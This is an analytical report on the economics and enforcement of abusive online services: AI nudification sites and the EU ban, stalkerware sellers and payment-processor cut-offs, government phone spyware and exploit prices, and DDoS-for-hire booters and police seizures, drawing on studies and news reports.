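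San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024. By February 2026 the city had sued 22 operators, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Prices in 2026 were similar to those in July 2024, a month before the first suit, so there is no sign in these prices that the suits made images more expensive.

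Operators are hard to sue partly because they are hard to locate. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it surveyed, and none was registered solely in one country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. It used one company to collect the money and another to provide the service.

Under British law, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence since February 6, 2026, and an act that became law on April 29 makes supplying undressing tools a crime. On April 1, 163 of ISD's 181 sites were still accessible from the UK. Repeating that count would show whether the supply offence has had any effect.

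### The EU ban of December 2, 2026

The European Union went further than the United States by banning the tools themselves. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without the person's explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A €35 million fine would roughly match the highest estimate of what 85 undressing sites together earn in a year.

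Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. About one in six visits to the ten sites in October had come from the EU. Mantzarlis and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. In 2024 the free results had been blurred or watermarked, so the price of a first image may have fallen, although the earlier study did not test what the sites delivered.

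The test's unavoidable weakness is that an invented person cannot refuse consent, so an operator could argue that the site would have blocked a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or run legally protected tests with photos that real people have donated for the purpose.

The tenth site appeared to have been taken down. It operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It may be the site with companies in England and Belize, though neither source names it. An operator with legal ties to an EU country is more exposed to a European fine than one without them.

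National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and some countries were not ready. Austria had not named an authority by the ban's first day, as the Austrian Green party complained (Grüne, 2026). The Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading through their services. It is too early for traffic figures to show whether the ban has reduced use.

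*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of sexual fakes of members of the European Parliament, recommends that the EU place duties on suppliers as well. App stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars would have to check whom they serve, and could be liable for failing to prevent abuse. These companies are easier to find than the operators and can afford to pay a fine. But if every host had to vet every customer, millions of lawful websites would share the cost of catching a few hundred abusive ones. Requiring suppliers to drop sites that a regulator has already identified would cost lawful customers much less, provided the regulator could keep up as those sites moved to new addresses.

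## Phone spyware: parental control, partner surveillance and government tools

Stalkerware is software that secretly monitors another person's phone, most often a partner's. Its sellers depend on much the same companies as undressing sites do, including app stores, advertising networks and payment processors. But stalkerware sellers can more easily claim a lawful purpose, since parents may monitor their children and employers may monitor staff who agree to it. Governments pay millions for far more powerful spyware that breaks into phones remotely. Stalkerware is much cheaper, largely because the abuser already has access to the phone.

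### What the apps collect and what they cost

HelloSpy, an app advertised for catching unfaithful partners, cost the equivalent of 28 euros a month. An abuser needed the victim's phone for a few minutes to install it, which is usually easy for a partner to arrange. The app then uploaded messages, photos, browsing history and location to the seller's server, where the abuser could view them in any web browser, as Köver describes in *Paypal back to handling payments for an app that violent partners use*. The seller also advertised a way to switch on the microphone remotely. An American competitor, pcTattletale, recorded the screen and played it back as a video. It cost $99.99 for three devices, or about $33 each, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*.

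These prices exclude the most expensive equipment, the phone itself, which the victim has often paid for. It already has a microphone, a camera, satellite positioning and a data connection. Before smartphones, a jealous spouse who wanted the same information might have hired a private investigator. The mass market for phones has therefore probably lowered the cost of partner surveillance more than the market for parental control apps has.

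Sellers also spread the cost of the software over many brands. TechCrunch identified nine apps, including TheTruthSpy, that looked and worked almost identically. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, later urged regulators to investigate 1Byte, a Vietnamese company behind TheTruthSpy and similar apps. Selling one program under nine names costs little more than selling it under one, and if a payment company or app store blocks one name, customers can buy it under another.

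Many abusers don't need spyware. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a survey of 175 professionals at German women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had experienced abuse involving technology. Most often the abuser had signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to a computer. Stalkerware and Bluetooth trackers were reported far less often. The survey probably undercounts stalkerware, because the apps hide themselves and the figures are the professionals' estimates rather than victims' own answers. Still, it suggests that much of this surveillance would continue even if every stalkerware seller closed. Ordinary customers have paid for features such as linked devices and shared accounts, and an abuser who knows the password can use them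 for free.

### "Parental control" as legal cover

US federal law makes it a crime to sell or advertise a device that is "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Sellers therefore have a reason to emphasise lawful uses. A seller who advertises to parents and employers can argue that secret interception is not the product's main purpose, and can blame customers who use it on a partner.

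A seller can easily satisfy a rule about marketing by rewording its website, without changing the product. VICE's *PayPal Processes Payments for ‘Stalkerware’ Software Sold to Abusive Partners* describes an established seller whose site had told visitors that many spouses cheat and that a cell phone would reveal what they hid. While journalists were reporting on the company's hacked files, the company tried to remove every mention of spouses and promoted child and employee monitoring instead. PayPal's stated policy was to refuse products "marketed for illicit purposes", and it was still processing this seller's payments when VICE published.

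An app's behavior is a better test. According to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Stalkerware maker fined in the US and required to notify victims*, parental control apps make their presence explicitly and persistently known to the phone's user, while stalkerware hides. Malwarebytes reports in *More vulnerable stalkerware victims’ data exposed in new TheTruthSpy flaw* (2025) that TheTruthSpy's maker warned customers to obtain consent but also advertised a "stealth mode" that made the app completely invisible. Someone who has agreed to monitoring might not want an icon on the screen, but they have little need for an app designed to escape their notice.

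Some parents want to watch a child secretly, which may be lawful depending on the child's age and the country. Requiring a visible notification would remove that option, but they could still use an app that the child knows about. The rule would therefore limit them much less than it would limit abusers, who often buy these apps for their secrecy.

### How much of the demand was ever lawful?

The consumer subsidy would be large if most customers were parents and employers, and small if most were suspicious partners.

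The best evidence about pcTattletale comes from the investigation of its owner, Bryan Fleming. The website described the product as "employee and child monitoring software" but also advertised it as "100% Undetectable" (Cluley, 2026, *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty in rare stalkerware prosecution*). In late 2021 an undercover agent offered to promote pcTattletale for a commission. Fleming sent four advertising banners, one of which called it the "#1 catch a cheater spy app", and wrote that more women wanted to catch their man than the other way around. When the agent posed as a customer who wanted to put the software on a boyfriend's phone, Fleming offered to help install it.

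Investigators searched Fleming's email and found several customers who wanted help spying on partners. One worried that the purchase would appear on a boyfriend's card statement, and Fleming replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan". A disguised charge makes the buyer less likely to be caught, which lowers the expected penalty for misuse. The emails show that Fleming knew about the misuse, but not what share of customers misused the software, because people who need help are more likely to write and investigators were looking for incriminating messages.

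Advertising gives broader evidence of demand from suspicious partners. Periwinkle Doerfler, a researcher at New York University, searched Google and its app store for phrases such as "catch cheating spouse cellphone" and over ten days found 7,776 ads for more than 200 spyware apps. Companies seldom keep paying for ads that bring no customers, so these partners must have been a worthwhile market. Doerfler chose the phrases to find such ads, however, so the count doesn't show how much of the companies' advertising was aimed at partners rather than parents.

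Customer records leaked in February 2026 don't show whether people bought phone-tracking apps to monitor children or partners. A hacker took 536,000 records from the website of a Ukrainian company allegedly behind several such apps, according to TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists*. The records list email addresses, the product bought, the price paid, the card type and the card's last four digits. TechCrunch confirmed that they were genuine by checking invoice numbers against the company's payment pages. The records don't include payment dates, so they also can't show whether sales were rising or falling.

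The leak shows that enough customers paid by Visa or Mastercard to suggest that ordinary card processing was central to the business. It also made misuse riskier in one respect, since the names and purchases of customers who expected secrecy could now be exposed.

The evidence suggests that lawful customers may have paid for some of this software, but nobody has shown that they paid for most of it. The advertising, the software's invisibility on the phone and customers' emails all suggest that people monitoring their partners are an important market. The lawful market most clearly helps sellers by giving them an explanation to offer app stores, payment companies and courts.

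### How stalkerware makers earned money

*Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware* (Gibson, Frost and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of how these apps earn money. The researchers recovered readable code from 6,432 Android samples, which members of the Coalition Against Stalkerware had collected between July 2020 and November 2021, and searched it for advertising tools and payment terms. Many samples were different versions of the same app, so the total greatly overstates the number of separate products.

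The team identified at least one source of income in 67 percent of the samples. Twenty-seven percent contained an advertising library, which is ready-made code that displays ads to earn the developer money, compared with 53 percent of popular ordinary apps. Among the stalkerware apps with such libraries, 99 percent used Google's AdMob, even though its rules already prohibited stalkerware.

Despite this dependence on a single company, AdMob was probably less of a bottleneck than banks were for spam sellers. Only 183 samples, about 3 percent, relied on advertising alone. Even if Google had enforced its rules perfectly, most makers would still have had another way to earn money, or no advertising to lose.

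Payment methods were more varied. The researchers found mentions of Google's billing system in the code of 733 samples, Visa in 669, Mastercard in 608, the payment company Square in 574 and PayPal in 557. Only nine samples mentioned cryptocurrency, which most undressing sites accepted. Stalkerware makers apparently had less need for it because they could still use ordinary payment companies. However, a mention of Visa in the code doesn't prove that anyone paid with a Visa card.

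### Google's 2020 ban

Google banned stalkerware from its Play Store starting October 1, 2020. Monitoring apps could stay if they did not present themselves as secret surveillance, did not hide what they did, and displayed a permanent notification and a recognisable icon. They also could not link to a version outside the store that broke these rules.

To study the effect, Gibson and colleagues took apps that first appeared in a malware database within a year of the change and sorted them into three groups. They searched the apps for the code that connects an app to Google's billing system.

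| Group | Samples | Share with Google's billing code |
|---|---|---|
| First seen before the ban | 112 | 57% |
| First seen before the ban and still in the store | 59 | 83% |
| First seen after the ban, outside the store | 300 | 15% |

The researchers conclude that the ban pushed makers to other payment processors. The fall from 57 to 15 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Google's billing works only for apps in its store, and the last group contains only apps outside it, so the researchers' choice of group almost guaranteed a low figure.

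The study's other counts don't clearly show where the money went, either. Mentions of PayPal, Square, Visa, American Express and Discover were less common in the later apps than in those from before the ban. Only mentions of Mastercard and the word "subscription" became more common. Makers may have moved payment to their websites, where a search of the app's code would miss it. That would still be displacement, but the study doesn't measure its extent or cost.

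The evidence that Google enforced the ban poorly is better. Ten months after the ban took effect, 145 of the apps were still in the store, and 129 remained at the end of October 2021. The researchers ran 16 apps whose descriptions mentioned tracking or hidden icons, and 12 failed to show that they were running in the background. One was a pcTattletale app whose only function was to guide customers to a download outside the store, the sort of workaround the new rules prohibited.

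Nine of the 16 apps were free and had no ads or paid upgrades. Blocking payments would not affect these apps unless they led customers to a paid product or their makers sold the data the apps collected. The team found tools for selling data but could not tell how often stalkerware makers used them. App store removals can reach free apps, and payment blocks can reach sellers outside the stores, so the two measures work better together.

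### Back on PayPal under another name

HelloSpy is a simple test of making it harder for spyware sellers to get paid, because PayPal blocked the seller more than once. In February 2019 PayPal closed HelloSpy's account after VICE asked about it. The seller's website had promoted the app beside a picture of a man holding a woman with a bruised face, so PayPal did not have to weigh a plausible claim that the app was for protecting children.

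Later that year Köver found that customers could use PayPal again, because the seller had opened an account under a new company name. PayPal closed that account within hours of an inquiry, but a few days later the seller was back under another name.

Köver could not find out why PayPal had failed to recognise the seller. The app had kept its name, which appeared during payment, and customers still came from the same website. The seller also had five other apps, some of which still accepted PayPal, and about a dozen other stalkerware makers used PayPal too. PayPal acted when journalists asked about an account, whereas it had help from researchers who kept finding sellers' new accounts when it acted against services that sell attacks on websites.

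Nobody has published what the evasion cost. The seller must have spent some time and perhaps a fee on each new company name, and lost some sales while the account was closed. At a steady rate of sales, a week without income costs a business about 2 percent of its yearly revenue. The seller also risked losing existing subscribers if their automatic payments stopped with the old account. There is no sign that customers paid more. PayPal could have raised the cost considerably by checking for the product's name, because the seller would then have had to rename the app, replace the website and find new customers.

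A TechCrunch investigation, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, found that 1Byte, the maker of TheTruthSpy, channelled customers' payments into accounts at the payment processors PayPal and Stripe. It opened these accounts under false American identities, using forged passports and Social Security numbers. According to Business2Community, the company earned at least $2 million from TheTruthSpy subscriptions.

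No figure is available for what the forgeries cost. As a rough comparison, at the high-risk rates in the survey by Thomas and colleagues, banks would have kept $200,000 to $400,000 of $2 million in card payments. If 1Byte spent less than this on false identities, deceiving an ordinary processor was cheaper than being an openly high-risk customer. The fraud also exposed the people behind 1Byte to prosecution for more than selling spyware, although they worked in Hanoi, where American authorities could not easily reach them.

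### Bans, fines and a guilty plea

American authorities have pursued a few sellers directly, with very different results.

| Seller | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| StealthGenie | 2014 | Guilty plea, $500,000 fine, no prison |
| SpyFone | 2021 | Ban from the surveillance business, security audits, no fine |
| pcTattletale | 2026 | Guilty plea, $5,000 fine, forfeiture, one day already served |

SpyFone's apps secretly collected photos, messages, browsing histories and locations. Customers had to disable some of a phone's protections to install the apps, which then appeared in its settings as "System Service". In 2018 a hacker accessed data about roughly 2,200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that SpyFone's owner, Scott Zuckerman, had falsely told customers that the company was working with security firms and would cooperate with the police. In a 2021 settlement, Zuckerman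 accepted a ban on selling or promoting any surveillance product and agreed to independent security checks on any of his other businesses that collected personal information online.

In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift or relax the order, arguing that SpyFone had closed and that compliance cost more than $100,000 a year. Of 27 public comments, about 21 opposed the request. Two of the six in favour came from Zuckerman's close friends and a third from Zuckerman himself. The FTC refused on December 5, 2025. It had found violations in three of the previous four years, and it said Zuckerman could avoid most of the expense by running businesses that didn't collect personal information online.

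If Zuckerman's figure is right, the order costs 20 times Fleming's one-time fine every year. But this is mainly the cost of handling data in other businesses, so it doesn't measure how much the ban costs someone who wants to return to selling stalkerware.

The ban's effect on the trade is also uncertain. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that opposed Zuckerman's request, cited a December 2022 TechCrunch report on a newer phone-monitoring operation called SpyTrac. Online work profiles indicated that SpyFone's technical lead and other developers had worked on SpyTrac, and had also worked with Zuckerman at a different company. Zuckerman denied any connection to SpyTrac. The developers' involvement would not prove that he broke the ban, but it illustrates a weakness of banning one owner, since the programmers can build a similar product for someone else.

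Fleming's case took longer. Federal agents began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021, and arrested Fleming in December 2022. Fleming's lawyer said Fleming learned from the arrest that the product was illegal. Yet the business kept running until a breach closed it in May 2024. A hacker defaced its website and exposed its data, including details of the private lives of people its customers had been spying on. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* reports that the intruder counted more than 300 million stored screenshots.

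Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026 to one count of making, selling and advertising an interception device. The maximum sentence was 15 years, but sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, given the plea and a clean record. In April a judge imposed a $5,000 fine and no further time in custody, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*. heise online reports a total of $5,100 and that Fleming also had to forfeit assets connected with the crime.

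The fine equals the price of about 50 subscriptions. Fleming told the court that pcTattletale gained around 1,200 customers a year, so at $99.99 each, new subscriptions would have covered the fine in a little over two weeks. The intruder counted 138,000 customers, but 16 years at Fleming's rate would produce only about 19,000. The intruder's count may include people who registered without paying. If more of them paid than Fleming's rate implies, the fine was even smaller relative to the company's revenue.

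One conviction among roughly 100 investigated sites suggests that sellers had little to fear from the fine alone. A one-in-100 chance of paying $5,000 is an expected fine of $50, half the price of one subscription. This leaves out legal costs, forfeiture, the loss of the business and possible prison time, and further cases may follow. At the same conviction rate, a $500,000 fine like StealthGenie's would raise the expected fine to $5,000.

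The lack of victim statements to the court may also have helped Fleming. heise online could not tell from the file how hard the government had tried to find victims. People can't complain about monitoring they don't know about, so some settlements require the seller to notify them. A 2023 New York settlement imposed a $410,000 penalty and required the seller to send notices that included sources of help for victims of domestic violence. Such notices make an abuser more likely to be discovered, but they can also endanger the victim if the abuser sees them first.

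Eva Galperin, the EFF's director of cybersecurity, expects Fleming's conviction to discourage sellers in the United States but notes that many work elsewhere. A report Galperin worked on found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. That small decline came before the conviction. Breaches may have been a greater threat to these businesses. Whittaker's *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned* counts at least 26 operations since 2017 that hackers breached or that exposed their own data.

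### Did NSO Group grow out of phone support?

Government spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can break into a fully updated phone without the buyer holding it or knowing its passcode. A popular account of NSO's origin makes Pegasus sound like another consumer product adapted for surveillance.

Before founding NSO in 2010, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie started CommuniTake, whose software let support staff control a customer's phone remotely if the customer agreed. Hulio says an intelligence service saw the product and wanted the same access without the customer's agreement. This part of the account rests largely on the founders' word.

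Support software, however, works because the phone's owner lets it in. Pegasus needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the phone's software, and it needs new exploits as manufacturers fix the old flaws. Developing them is the expensive part. The support business may have supplied the idea and some experience, though a third founder, Niv Karmi, came from Israeli intelligence. Governments, rather than the support business's customers, paid for the years of finding ways into locked phones.

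NSO's prices reflected this. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the company charged a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones. That comes to $115,000 a phone, around 3,500 times what pcTattletale charged. A hundred additional targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. Such a steep discount would be expected if most of the cost lay in creating the tool.

### One exploit for millions of identical phones

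Exploit brokers buy code for breaking into phones from researchers and resell it, mainly to governments. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into an iPhone remotely, and by 2019 it was offering $2 million for an attack that required no action from the victim. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. These were public offers with conditions attached, not records of sales. The offers rose partly because phones became harder to break into, but growing demand from governments would push them up too.

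Consumers make phone exploits more useful to governments by buying hundreds of millions of phones that run nearly the same software. A $5 million exploit costs $500,000 per target if a government uses it on ten people, and $5,000 per target if it uses it on a thousand. If every phone ran different software, the government would need a new exploit for each target. Phone buyers don't pay for the exploits, so there is hardly any consumer subsidy in the usual sense.

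The risk of discovery limits this saving. Each use of an exploit gives investigators another chance to find it. Once the manufacturer knows about the flaw, it can send the same repair to every affected phone. Buyers therefore have a reason to keep their best exploits for a few important targets.

### Phone buyers also pay for defence

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 range, after about five years of work. Many exploits trick a program into reading or changing memory it should not touch. The processor in the new phones gives blocks of memory secret tags, and the phone stops any program that tries to use a block without the matching tag. An attacker who finds a memory flaw now also has to get past the tags, which should require more flaws and more labour.

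Apple hasn't published what this protection cost. It sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, so a hypothetical budget of $1 billion would add about $5 to each phone sold in one year. No individual at risk from government spyware could have paid for a new processor design. Journalists and dissidents get this protection at a low price because millions of buyers whom no government wants to spy on share the cost.

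Apple also uses money from phone buyers to compete with the brokers. In October 2025 it raised its top reward for reporting an exploit from $1 million to $2 million, and bonuses can take the total above $5 million. A researcher may accept less from Apple than from a broker, because selling to Apple carries less legal and moral risk.

These defences make breaking in more expensive, but they don't help much when someone who can unlock the phone installs the spyware. Holt (2026), in *A spyware app was reportedly on the App Store for six months*, describes UltraMob, a government spyware app that could reach an iPhone's microphone, photos and WhatsApp chats. Tagged memory also doesn't stop a partner who knows the passcode. A clear list of linked devices and an alert about a new sign-in are more likely to expose that partner than a processor that costs a government millions of dollars to defeat.

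## DDoS-for-hire: payment cut-offs and seizures compared

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a server or internet connection with traffic from many computers until it slows down or fails. Websites called booters, or stressers, sell such attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month. Booters, like stalkerware sellers, once relied on PayPal, and in 2014 researchers began reporting booters' accounts to PayPal. Police have since seized dozens of booter websites. Several research groups count DDoS attacks continuously, so the effects of these measures are easier to compare than in any of the earlier cases.

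### What a few dollars buys

The customer types the victim's address into a web form, and the booter's rented servers carry out the attack. Most booters sell amplification attacks. Their servers send small requests to badly configured machines elsewhere on the internet and forge the victim's address as the return address, so the much larger replies go to the victim. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) bought attacks on their own server from 15 booters. The replies were on average 26 to 603 times as large as the requests, depending on the type of machine.

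The misconfigured machines include home routers and game consoles, according to Brian Krebs's security blog, KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Their owners pay for the equipment and the connection, so they unknowingly subsidize the booters. All 15 booters also used Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks, because rival booters often attack one another.

These savings keep attacks cheap. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy analysed a leaked database from vDOS, one of the largest booters. vDOS earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, or about 65 cents per attack. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues paid one booter $178.84 for its premium service and received about a quarter of the advertised traffic, which was still enough to take down many websites.

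### Games and the Mirai botnet

Most targets are home internet connections and gaming servers. Players use booters to take revenge on one another (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ad Targeting Gamers Successfully Cuts Cybercrime*) or to disconnect an opponent and win the match.

Lawful demand for online games creates the rivalries and the targets, but the buyers of attacks, not game sales, cover the cost of booters. Booters mostly serve people attacking someone else, although their operators claim that network operators use them to test their own equipment. Cutting off a booter's payments therefore does very little harm to lawful customers, unlike restricting image editors or parental control apps.

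Competition between Minecraft servers led to Mirai, a far more powerful tool. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that attack on command, made up largely of internet-connected cameras and routers. Players spend money on popular, privately run servers and leave those that keep failing, so a server's owner can gain customers when a rival goes offline. Investigators later said three young Americans built Mirai to get ahead in this business.

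*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, reports that Mirai's source code appeared on HackForums, a large hacking forum, on September 30, 2016, apparently because one of its creators feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Anyone could now build a similar botnet without writing the malware themselves. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked the internet infrastructure company Dyn, causing outages at Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and PayPal. Mirai's three creators helped investigators and received five years' probation.

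### Reporting booters' PayPal accounts

Karami and colleagues found 60 booters that took PayPal. For about six weeks from April 22, 2014, their software visited each one, started a purchase and logged in to PayPal. The payment page's code identified the seller's account, so the software could stop before paying. The researchers reported these accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts and any money in them, and investigated further booters itself.

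The team measured the effect on 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time before the reports began. The average life of a PayPal account fell from nearly eight days to about three. Before the intervention, 70 to 80 percent of the booters could take PayPal on a given day. That share fell to around 50 percent within a day or two and later to about 10 percent, then fluctuated between 10 and 30 percent. A booter that stayed online but took only Bitcoin counted as inactive, so these percentages measure access to PayPal rather than closures, of which there were seven.

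The timing and size of the drop make another cause unlikely, although there was no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone. It is much less clear how long the drop would have lasted, because monitoring ended in late July, about seven weeks after the first reports.

Most of the surviving booters added other payment methods, chiefly Bitcoin. Others hid their web address from PayPal by sending customers through an intermediate site, or made customers ask for payment details in a support ticket. One used 22 PayPal accounts in those seven weeks. Operators kept using PayPal despite the risk of having their money frozen, which is good evidence that customers were reluctant to switch and that Bitcoin was a poor substitute.

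Leaked and publicly posted data from three booters fit this explanation. Asylum Stresser and a booter the researchers call VDO took PayPal, and 15 and 23 percent of their registered users, respectively, bought subscriptions. At Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin, fewer than 2 percent did. But Lizard Stresser's operators had attacked the Xbox and PlayStation networks at Christmas 2014 to advertise it, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. Its support tickets are more direct evidence, since users asked to pay by PayPal in 42 of the 225.

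### What happened to vDOS's income

The leaked vDOS database covers the period before and after PayPal acted against the service in 2015. Monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record, according to the study's figures in KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

In August 2015, vDOS's PayPal income was $12,458 (44 percent) below its average for the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing about half the loss. The owners then tried smaller card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 in June 2016, probably because the processors kept discovering what vDOS sold. By July 2016, Bitcoin was the only payment method left.

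*Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues estimated that only 11 percent of PayPal customers switched.

An anonymous commenter on Krebs's blog argued that the owners were now better off. The commenter claimed that PayPal had frozen so many accounts that less than half the money used to reach the owners, whereas they could keep all $20,000 in Bitcoin. Nobody can check this, but the database doesn't contradict it, since it records what customers paid rather than what the owners kept. Whether or not the owners kept more, attacks fell from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000, although some of the lost customers may have gone to other booters.

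### The seizures of December 2018

On December 19, 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter web addresses and arrested three operators. To measure the effect on the whole market, Collier and colleagues used honeypots, computers that imitate the misconfigured machines booters exploit. When a booter tries to use one in an attack, the honeypot records the intended victim without passing on the attack traffic.

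The researchers modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as follows:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of an intervention

The effect applies only to the weeks when the intervention seems to have mattered. For the FBI seizures it was −0.393, or roughly 32 percent fewer attacks than the trend and season would predict (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
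|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a vDOS offender, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A Mirai author's second sentencing, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizures, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the modelled trend, then matched them to events in the news, which makes coincidental matches more likely. The largest fall in the table followed a court sentencing that closed no booter, so something else probably caused at least part of it. The differences between countries are more convincing. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent while they fell in most other countries, presumably because booter users retaliated.

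The HackForums closure lasted longest. It was a change of platform policy rather than a seizure, and the forum's owner made it after a phone call from an FBI agent. Customers lost the main place where they could compare booters, so finding one that worked took more work.

Kopp and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the FBI seizures after examining traffic at two internet providers and a major exchange where networks connect. Requests to the misconfigured machines fell sharply, but neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. One seized booter was attracting visitors at a new address three days later.

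Collier and colleagues suggest that the other team's four months of data covered too short a period to account for seasonal effects. The two studies also measured different things. Honeypots receive the requests that booters send, and both teams found fewer of these requests, so honeypot counts may exaggerate how much relief victims got.

### The second campaign, in 2022 and 2023

The police tried again on a larger scale four years later. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had already targeted in December. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police, who redirected visitors from the seized addresses to a page the researchers ran, so the researchers could count the people who kept trying to reach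 a closed booter.

Twenty-five of the 48 booters returned after the first wave of seizures, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 returned after the second, in a median of 42 hours. Most had bought an address almost identical to the old one, but the new addresses drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones. Three-quarters of the visitors the researchers counted had tried only one seized address, so many customers may not have known where else to go.

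The team measured attacks using two honeypot networks, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the running totals that booters publish to impress buyers. The team's model resembles the one above, and the last column of the table converts the model's coefficients into percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before the first wave | After | Fall after adjusting for trend and season |
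|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40 percent. The estimates are imprecise, and for Hopscotch the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 62 percent. Netscout's alerts come from the networks under attack, so they suggest victims got some relief this time, though less than the honeypots imply. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures, so the researchers treat their figure as an upper limit.

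Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new ones replaced many of those that closed. Some operators had also prepared for another seizure. The median time between registering a new address and reopening fell from eight hours to two.

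The first wave persuaded some operators to leave. One wrote the next day that the income was "risky and unsustainable", and another later offered the booter's source code for sale.

### Warning people who search for a booter

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that DDoS attacks are illegal. They left the price unchanged but raised the penalty that prospective customers expected.

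Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where nobody saw the adverts. The comparison works only because attackers and victims are often in the same country. They set both series to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on the UK stayed flat until August, then jumped and began growing again.

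The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. If the adverts caused the growth to stop for more than half a year, that was a remarkable result for the money. Law enforcement may also have contributed. A British court sentenced a teenager for offences connected with vDOS just before the campaign began, and police arrested alleged Webstresser administrators in Britain and elsewhere in April. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed, short-lived effects. The University of Cambridge's *Prevention better than cure at keeping young users from getting involved* also raises the question of who should hold the police accountable for targeted messages like these.

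The NCA later set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites received 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave of seizures, but interest faded about a week after peaking.

### When payment pressure works

The idea of reporting booters' accounts came from research on spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in junk email and traced the payments to identify the three banks behind most spam sales. *Priceless* (2012), by McCoy and colleagues, studied a campaign by brand owners that used test purchases and complaints to the card networks. Sellers in both trades depended on a few payment companies that were willing to drop them once somebody identified the accounts.

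Customers' habits mattered just as much. People who buy pills from a spam email or order an attack on a gaming rival generally want to pay the way they pay for everything else. Booter customers in particular seldom take much trouble, even to hide an illegal purchase. In the 2022 and 2023 data, only about 2 percent of visits to seized booters came through services that hide the visitor's IP address.

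DDoS-for-hire services could replace a lost payment account more easily than spam sellers could. Karami and colleagues estimate that a dedicated card-processing account cost spam sellers $25,000 to $50,000, which the largest could afford because they took in millions of dollars a month. Asylum Stresser earned about $35,000 in 18 months, so it had to use ordinary PayPal accounts. These were cheap to open and quick to replace, so payment cut-offs worked only while somebody kept looking for new accounts.

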